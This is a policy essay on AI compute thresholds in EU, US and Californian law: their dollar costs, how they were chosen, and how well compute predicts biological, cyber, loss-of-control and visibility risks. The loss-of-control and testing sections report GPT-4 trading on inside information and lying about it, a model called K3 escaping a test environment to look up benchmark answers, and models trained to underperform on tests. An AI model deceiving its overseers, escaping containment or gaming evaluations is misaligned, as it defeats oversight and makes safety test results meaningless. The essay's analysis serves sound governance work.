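In recital 111 of the AI Act, EU legislators based their threshold on the view that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. They considered training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. They therefore set an "initial threshold" and expected the EU to adjust it and add benchmarks later.

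This justifies using a compute threshold but doesn't explain why it was set at 10^25. The European Commission says in its published questions and answers that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that the Commission may change it so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". In other words, 10^25 reflected the training compute of the leading models in 2023.

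The recital gives two reasons for adjusting the threshold: algorithmic improvement and more efficient hardware. If the threshold tracked a fixed danger, better algorithms would call for a lower number. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper, but that would be a strange reason to raise a threshold based on danger, since a model trained with 10^25 operations is no safer for having cost half as much. Raising the threshold for this reason makes sense if the aim is to single out the leading developers, who will use the cheaper hardware to train larger models.

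The recital also says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk, so they were meant to do more than rank models. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that the most advanced models would also be the riskiest, so one number could identify both.

The EU attached heavier duties to a lower threshold than the American order did. Heim and Koessler instead recommend higher thresholds for stricter requirements, other things being equal, because compute is too crude a measure to justify costly duties for many companies. The most likely explanation is that EU legislators wanted rules for models Europeans were already using, whereas the Americans wanted information about future models.

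### The two thresholds in money

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out what the thresholds meant in dollars in 2024. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a company used Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 percent of their maximum speed and paid $2 for each hour on each chip. A chip would then perform about 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the American threshold would take

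10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

This comes to $69.4 million. Clark added half again for bugs and failed hardware.

| Estimate | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Not given | Nearly $100 million or more |
| Heim and Koessler, 2024 | $7 million | $70 million |
| Clark, H100 chips without mishaps | $6.9 million | $69.4 million |
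| Clark, H100 chips with mishaps | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| European Commission, 2025 | Tens of millions of euros | Not given |

The Commission's figure is higher, perhaps because it includes more than computing time. Heim and Koessler leave out staff and any compute beyond the main training run, and Clark's figures cover only the chips.

The price of an operation has probably fallen since Clark's estimate. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every 2.1 years. If that trend held for the two and a half years since, his $104 million would now be about $46 million and his $10.4 million about $4.6 million. Actual prices may differ because rental prices also depend on demand, and the best chips were still in short supply in 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

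According to figures from Heim and Koessler, the compute used for the largest models grew about fourfold each year up to 2023. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about 20 months. The two thresholds were therefore less than two years apart on the trend lawmakers could see when they chose them, even though the gap looks large in dollars.

Clark said that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, including European ones such as Mistral. He guessed that Mistral's latest large model was already above 10^25. He therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected when it drafted the law.

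### Whether anyone derived a number from a danger

This history suggests that both numbers reflected the state of the industry in 2023. The EU put its threshold just below the best existing model, and the US put its threshold above it. If so, a company crossed the US threshold by using more training compute than the best model of 2023, not by reaching a level at which anyone had found models to be dangerous.

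To derive a threshold from danger instead, policymakers could follow the order Heim and Koessler recommend: decide which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric captures those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and which requirements to impose. For biological weapons, officials would need to test how much models of several sizes help a novice, find the size at which the help becomes serious, and convert that size into training operations. They would have to repeat this for hacking and for models evading control, and the three thresholds would probably differ.

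The official explanations for the US executive order's 10^26 threshold and the EU's 10^25 threshold include no analysis linking either number to a particular danger. The Commerce Department counted the companies its threshold would cover, and the Commission referred to the most advanced models. Officials might have done such an analysis privately, but Commerce had good reason to mention it in 2024, when it asked for public comment on the threshold. The separate 10^23 threshold for biological-sequence models is aimed at a specific danger, but its size may also reflect the models that existed in that field.

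There is a good reply to this objection to 10^26. Wiener and Anderljung's group both started from the judgment that existing models did not have the most dangerous capabilities. On that view, the threshold marks the end of the range that developers had tested and found acceptable, and the risks above it are unknown because nobody has tested there.

This gives 10^26 a real but general connection to danger, whether the unknown danger is a pathogen, a cyberattack or an escape. The connection weakens with time. The same reasoning would support raising the threshold if developers found that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations was harmless, or lowering it if they found that one trained with 5 × 10^25 was dangerous. American lawmakers have kept the threshold at 10^26. The EU can't defend 10^25 this way, because it deliberately set its threshold to cover models that were already on the market.

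Critics have called the American threshold of 10^26 arbitrary, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* does. They are right about the exact figure, since the only reason to choose 10^26 over 7 × 10^25 is that it is round. The order of magnitude was a more reasoned choice. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered several chatbots already in use, and one of 10^28 might have covered nothing for years.

### How many models are above each threshold

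Companies rarely publish their training compute, so any count of large models relies partly on outside estimates. The Commerce Department cited Epoch AI's tally for its September 2024 statement about 10^26. ABC News reported the same month that no publicly available model had crossed that threshold, though some companies had probably begun to build one. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* still reported none.

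This was later than the earlier trend implied. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's estimated 2.2 × 10^25 would have reached 10^26 in about 13 months, in the spring of 2024. For most of the short time the executive order was in force, its general threshold therefore applied to models that companies were planning or training, and to hardly any that people could use. Such a threshold suited a rule about advance notice but would have been a poor way to deal with a danger that officials thought was already present.

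The threshold no longer applies only to future models. In early 2026, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a claim that assumes OpenAI had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

In December 2023, Hacker could name only two likely candidates for the EU's 10^25 threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, in line with Clark's prediction.

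### The dispute over raising the EU threshold

By the summer of 2025, before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply, France and Germany were pushing to raise the threshold. They wanted to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets a provider contest its classification, so these experts presumably wanted an easier or clearer way to do it.

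The Commission planned to brief national governments at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. It can change the threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. It preferred to do that separately from a wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules, where the threshold would also have been subject to bargaining.

France and Germany had a commercial motive, but the text of the Act supports their position. If the threshold exists to single out the most advanced models, it has to rise as those models use more compute. If the largest training runs had kept growing fourfold each year after December 2023, they would be 64 times as large three years later. Keeping the threshold in the same position relative to them would mean raising it from 10^25 to about 6.4 × 10^26, which is higher than California's threshold.

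Someone mainly concerned about weapons could reply that raising the threshold wouldn't make the models below it any safer. Anderljung and colleagues, who expected better algorithms to make those models more capable, had suggested that a compute threshold might fall automatically over time, by a formula linked to new models' scores on standard tests. Like their paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses 10^26, but it describes the threshold as one that is supposed to rise, so that it affects only a few systems.

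Changes in risk can also justify a higher threshold, however. The European Commission mentions that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, for example by fixing the software flaws they are good at finding. A model that posed a systemic risk when it was new might then stop posing one, and the EU could raise the threshold without giving up on safety. But it would need evidence that defenses had improved, and the growing number of models above 10^25 isn't evidence of that.

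The Commission could also keep 10^25 and add a second, higher threshold, since it has said it might adjust the current one or add others. Companies with models between the two could then have lighter duties, though the Commission hasn't proposed what those duties would be.

In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. In late July, days before enforcement began, Article 51 still used 10^25, the number negotiators had chosen to fit the models of 2023.

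## Whether training compute tracks each of these risks

A compute threshold can track a risk even if nobody based the threshold on that risk, provided that the models trained with the most compute are also the riskiest. Evidence since 2023 supports that assumption much better for some risks than for others.

### The case for compute

The argument for a compute threshold has four premises:

1. General-purpose models become more capable as developers use more training compute.
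2. More capable models can do more harm, whether people misuse them or the models pursue goals their developers did not intend.
3. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure afterward.
4. Only a few companies can afford this much compute.

Therefore, a compute threshold is a good way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

Scaling laws support the first premise. A language model's prediction error, called its "loss", falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Practical abilities improve less evenly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute.

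Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so the errors build up. As a rough illustration, if each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to use it for harm and how well society can defend itself.

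The third and fourth premises are about practicality. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could verify a customer's compute without seeing the model or its data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A regulator could therefore look at each run.

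Heim and Koessler want a threshold to give regulators visibility into large-scale risks and make companies spend enough on understanding them. They would also allow some precautionary safeguards above the threshold, if companies could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, which turned her argument into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

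Much of her evidence is about small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters, and Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B. She also notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to teach a network to classify cats, while a paper published a year later described doing the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

These examples show that developers can waste compute, but they are weaker evidence against a threshold than they look. Aya and BLOOM differ in parameters, which only partly determine training compute, and a small model can make up much of the difference by training on more text. The larger models that were outperformed were also not the best of their time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but points out that frontier language models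 have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. If dangerous abilities appear first at the frontier, a threshold can cover the models that have them, even though many large models are mediocre.

Hooker's more serious objection is that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is highly uncertain, but they think Hooker neglects what a threshold is for. An imprecise number is more acceptable if crossing it leads only to further testing.

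She also asks governments to explain which risks they mean, because it is otherwise hard to judge whether a threshold will reduce them. The answer differs considerably across the four targets.

### Biological misuse

The link between compute and danger is weakest for specialized biological tools. Heim and Koessler report that these tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their training data matters much more. A hundredth of 10^26 is 10^24, the amount used to train the protein model ESM3. The executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for biological-sequence models to try to address this.

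Even that threshold would have been far too high to cover some tools. MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, normally looks for compounds with low toxicity. When researchers reversed that goal, it generated tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. The Institute for Law & AI's article uses this case to argue that some models need so little compute that a threshold would not restrict them in practice.

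Lowering the threshold further would conflict with the premise that only a few companies are affected. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The review also describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. This exclusion may have made the model safer, but its training compute doesn't reflect that.

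General-purpose models fit the argument better. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), by researchers at Peking University, tested 32 language models with 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins. Software then checked whether each answer was biologically plausible and probably toxic. Most models complied freely, and up to 50.7 percent of a model's answers passed all the checks. The results depended mainly on how well a model could generate biological sequences and much less on its safety training, and a model's refusal rate did not predict how dangerous its answers were.

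This supports the second premise, that more capable models can do more harm, though nobody made the proteins in a laboratory. But the capability that mattered was writing protein sequences. Training compute is a reasonable guide to a chatbot's general ability, and so to how well it could coach a beginner, but a less certain guide to this specific skill.

The two kinds of model also work together. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 do well on biological research tasks when they have the right tools, and predicts that agents will use protein-design software. Suppose a general model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train learns to operate a protein model that took 10^24. Their combined training compute is below the American threshold of 10^26, yet the pair could help a user in ways that neither could alone.

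### Cyber misuse

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published an unusually direct test of what makes a model good at hacking. It was about to release a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro with open weights, and it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how several models did on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

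| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro presumably took similar amounts of compute, so the 9.5-point difference between them comes from the data. A compute threshold can't detect such a difference. But removing the data had a small effect compared with the improvement over K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, and that its hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased.

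Hacking therefore seems hard to separate from general programming skill. This supports using compute as a proxy, because a company that trains a very large coding model will probably get one that is good at hacking, whether or not it wants that. The imaginary company that deleted its virology and hacking data to avoid danger would probably have reduced its model's hacking ability less than it hoped.

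K3's jump from 33.3 to 81 percent on the hacking test also shows a limit of any threshold, since a model crosses it only once. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. By the usual formula, it would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after training on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1 405B learned from. If K3 had already crossed that threshold, the later training that more than doubled its score would not have triggered it again.

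DeepSeek's model is harder for defenders of compute to explain. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1-Flash as having 552 billion parameters, with only 8 billion active when it reads and 16 billion when it writes. Using the larger number:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.04 × 10^14 tokens

To reach the EU threshold, DeepSeek would have had to train V4.1-Flash on 104 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Unless DeepSeek used an extraordinary amount of text or reinforcement learning, the model is below the EU threshold and far below the American one. Yet it solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3, which needs more than six times as many operations per token. Moonshot ran the test itself, but it had no obvious reason to favor a competitor's model.

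Government testing gives more support to compute as a measure of cyber risk. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, evaluated K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

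Those American models come from companies that train on a very large scale but don't disclose how much compute they used. The models most skilled at hacking were still at the frontier in the summer of 2026, as one would expect from Transformer's argument. But a model can be dangerous without being the best. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

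Specialized models matter for cyber risk too, though apparently less than in biology. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Microsoft uses a specialized model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, for 90 percent of its routine vulnerability scanning and keeps the more expensive GPT-5.4 for the most complex 10 percent. If attackers divided their work the same way, a compute threshold would be more useful for identifying the model they use on the hardest targets than the one they use for routine work.

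### Loss of control

The evidence is too limited to settle whether training compute is a good proxy for the risk of loss of control. Incidents have occurred, but no study compares how often models of different sizes escape their developers' control under the same conditions.

The incidents don't suggest that the American threshold of 10^26 operations marks a boundary. In November 2023 the evaluator Apollo Research showed that GPT-4 could trade on inside information and then lie about it without being told to do either. GPT-4 was well below the threshold, according to the outside estimate of its training compute. Constantin reports that in August 2026 it emerged that K3 had escaped from a test environment to find the answers to a benchmark online. K3 was probably below the threshold too, since it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

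There is a reasonable argument that compute still matters, because an agent has to be reliable over many steps to do serious damage without help. In the simulated network attack, the best models finished all 32 steps in seven attempts out of ten, and K3 in one out of ten. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, these results would imply success rates of

- 0.7^(1/32) ≈ 98.9 percent per step for the best model
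- 0.1^(1/32) ≈ 93.1 percent per step for K3.

A modest improvement in skill can thus turn an agent that usually gets stuck into one that usually finishes its task. If more training compute brings that improvement, it also makes an out-of-control agent more dangerous.

Heim and Koessler point out that better models are also more accurate and harder to trick, which should reduce failures such as an agent getting out of control. They thought it impossible to tell in 2024 whether this effect outweighed the greater damage that a capable model can do.

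Risk also depends on how a company uses the model. An agent with no internet connection can't break into another company's servers, however much compute went into its training. The number of agents matters too. Suppose an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance of at least one such event is about 10 percent over 1,000 tasks and more than 99 percent over 50,000, even though the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

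Compute is probably a better guide to how much harm a model could do outside human control than to how likely it is to escape that control. Its main advantage for this risk is that a duty based on compute can begin before training ends.

### Government visibility

Visibility needs few of the assumptions that cause trouble elsewhere, because the size of the training run is itself what officials want to know.

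Dean Ball is a critic of compute thresholds. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he took the basic intention of the 2023 executive order to be that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta should talk to the government about their plans. He considered thresholds fine for that "contingent and transitory need", but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs on developers.

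A threshold is also better at identifying companies than models, because a company has to cross it only once to come to the government's attention. OpenAI could release one model trained with more than 10^26 operations and ten trained with fewer, and officials would still know about the company.

The exceptions are companies that get good results from little compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* observes that startups, universities and Chinese companies under American export controls have strong reasons to use compute efficiently. DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro, for example, has 49 billion active parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and would need to train on about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. An American company that worked the same way could build some of the world's best open models without having to report under a rule like the 2023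 order's.

Decentralized training can hide a run that exceeds the compute threshold. If a company splits the run among many small sites, no single cluster is large enough to attract notice, and no single cloud company sees the whole run. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests responses including a memory limit for unmonitored clusters, a smaller maximum size for them, and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious data traffic. It acknowledges that lower limits would make monitoring more intrusive.

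### Better algorithms and falling thresholds

*The Closing Window* also states a condition that any training threshold has to meet, which is that models below the line remain harmless. Better algorithms make this less likely every year. One estimate in the Institute for Law & AI's article is that improved methods for language models do the work of a doubling of compute every nine months. If so, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after *t* months is

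original compute × 2^(−t/9)

The executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. By December 2026, developers could match the ability of a model trained with that much compute in October 2023 using about 5.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The EU threshold was agreed in December 2023, and its equivalent is now about 6.3 × 10^23 operations.

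These are extrapolations from older research, but recent models show the same tendency. Moonshot AI credits K3's design with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2. At that rate, 4 × 10^25 operations would achieve what previously took 10^26. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Pro, which the company is retiring, even though V4.1-Flash has at most a third as many active parameters. Some of the improvement may come from better data. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes filtering out weak machine-generated text and poor translations, which adds nothing to the count of training operations.

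The usual response is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Some people would do this by counting "effective compute", which adjusts for algorithmic progress much as economists adjust wages for inflation. A law could then refer to 10^25 operations "at 2023 efficiency", but there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

Lowering the threshold over time would keep the rule connected to danger, but the premise that only a few companies are affected would no longer hold. At the 2024 prices Clark used, a training run of 6.3 × 10^23 operations would cost about $440,000, which many startups and universities could afford. An EU threshold that instead kept pace with the largest models would now be about a thousand times as high, at the 6.4 × 10^26 operations worked out earlier.

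Heim and Koessler leave open whether thresholds should be raised or lowered. They add that a threshold could be raised for a practical reason, if so many companies cross it that oversight becomes too costly.

### Compute after pre-training, and distillation

When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written in 2025 with policy staff from Google DeepMind, argues that this is no longer the case.

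The main change is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent additional compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, partly because o1 also does more computation before answering. If GPT-4o had used 5 × 10^25 operations, this training would have raised the total to at most 5.5 × 10^25, which is not close to any threshold.

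EU and Californian law count later training, so the total will rise as companies do more of it. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, fast enough that it could soon make up most of the total. The count would then once again include most of what makes a model capable. But it would still weight all operations equally, even though an operation spent on reasoning training can improve a model far more than one spent on reading more web pages.

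Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, but they suggest lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten, to allow for later training. A regulator worried about what a fully trained model of 10^26 operations could do should therefore set the threshold at 10^25.

Distillation is a more direct way around a threshold. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" and gets much of its ability for a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. At the same ratio, a student of a teacher trained with 10^26 operations would take 3 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Under the EU guidelines, the teacher's own training doesn't count toward the student's total.

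The European Commission can still classify a student model by its abilities, as the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out, though the Commission has not yet used this power of designation. The teacher model must also exist before the student, and if its developer reported it, officials would have had some warning of what the student might be able to do.

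That second reply is weaker when one company distills another's model, because the company training the student model may never have crossed a threshold itself. But the student may not learn everything the original model can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much worse than American models at developing exploits. That is only one possible explanation, but if it is right, distillation passes on general skill more easily than the hardest and most dangerous abilities.

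### Compute spent when the model is used

Running a finished model is called inference. A user can get better results from the same model by running it for longer on a task, running it many times or giving it tools such as a web browser. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

The amounts involved can be tiny. In the government test, K3 had a limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network. At roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, an attempt would take

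2 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations

The compute that brings a model to the EU threshold would be enough for about 480,000 such attempts.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

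If the measure weighted training and inference equally, ten times as much inference would count the same as ten times as much training. The measure is probably closer to what a model can do in practice, but it loses the main advantage of training compute, which is that a developer can estimate it before training. A developer can't know that early how much inference its customers will use, and it may never find out if it publishes the model's weights.

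*Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes inference after a model's release from inference that a company uses during training, for example to generate problems and solutions for the next model. Inference after release could undermine training-compute thresholds. The effect of inference during training is less clear, and the EU's rules already count the part used to generate private synthetic data.

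A simpler option is to keep training compute as the trigger and have the duties cover how people use the model. Testers can give a model plenty of time and good tools, as the government institutes did with K3, and a law can require monitoring after release. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already covers risks from a model's use. This approach doesn't help with a model that never crosses the threshold.

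### Testing abilities, or choosing the developer

The most obvious alternative to a compute threshold is to test for the dangerous ability itself, as Executive Order 14409 now does for hacking. Testing would avoid most of the problems with algorithms, distillation and data. But results vary with the wording of a question and the tools available, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. K3's escape adds another difficulty, because the results are meaningless if a model looks up the answers.

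Tests also come too late to replace compute as a first filter. For risks that grow with wide use, Heim and Koessler suggest considering the number of users as well as compute.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentile would keep a rule focused on the leading models without new legislation. It would be a poor way to track a fixed danger, though, because it would always cover the top 5 percent, whether every model that year was dangerous or none was. A company might also not know until the end of the year whether its model was covered.

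*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends that governments monitor other inputs too, including data, inference and new algorithms. It notes that reliance on pre-training had kept regulation relatively focused and light, so broader monitoring would make regulation somewhat less simple.

Epoch AI suggests regulating organizations instead of individual models. This approach suits loss of control especially well, because a company's duties could then cover all its agents, its unreleased models and how it runs them, without disputes over which operations to count. It would also cover a teacher model and its student models together if one company made both.

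Choosing which companies to include is difficult. SB 53 bases its heavier duties on revenue, which leaves out a well-funded lab with nothing to sell. A rule could instead use the total compute a company uses for AI research and products in a year, including reasoning training, distillation and inference. It would still miss a small group that downloads an open model and removes its safeguards, but hardly any duty on developers would stop such a group.

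### How well compute flags each target

In this table, "completely" refers to how many of the models or companies of concern a threshold covers, and "precisely" refers to how many of the covered ones are of concern.

| Target | How early | How completely | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Before training, for large general models | Poorly: it covers the largest chatbots but misses most specialized tools | Poorly: leaving out dangerous data can change the risk without changing the compute |
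| Cyber misuse | Before training, but with no new signal when later training improves hacking | Partly: it covers the leading models but can miss efficient ones such as V4.1-Flash | Fairly well: large coding models tend to become good at hacking |
| Loss of control | Before training, so it can cover internal use | Uncertain: tools, access and the number of agents also matter | Uncertain: no good comparison of large and small models exists |
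| Government visibility | Before training, if companies must report their plans | Well for companies with the largest training runs, less well for efficient ones | Very well: the size of the run is itself what officials want to know |
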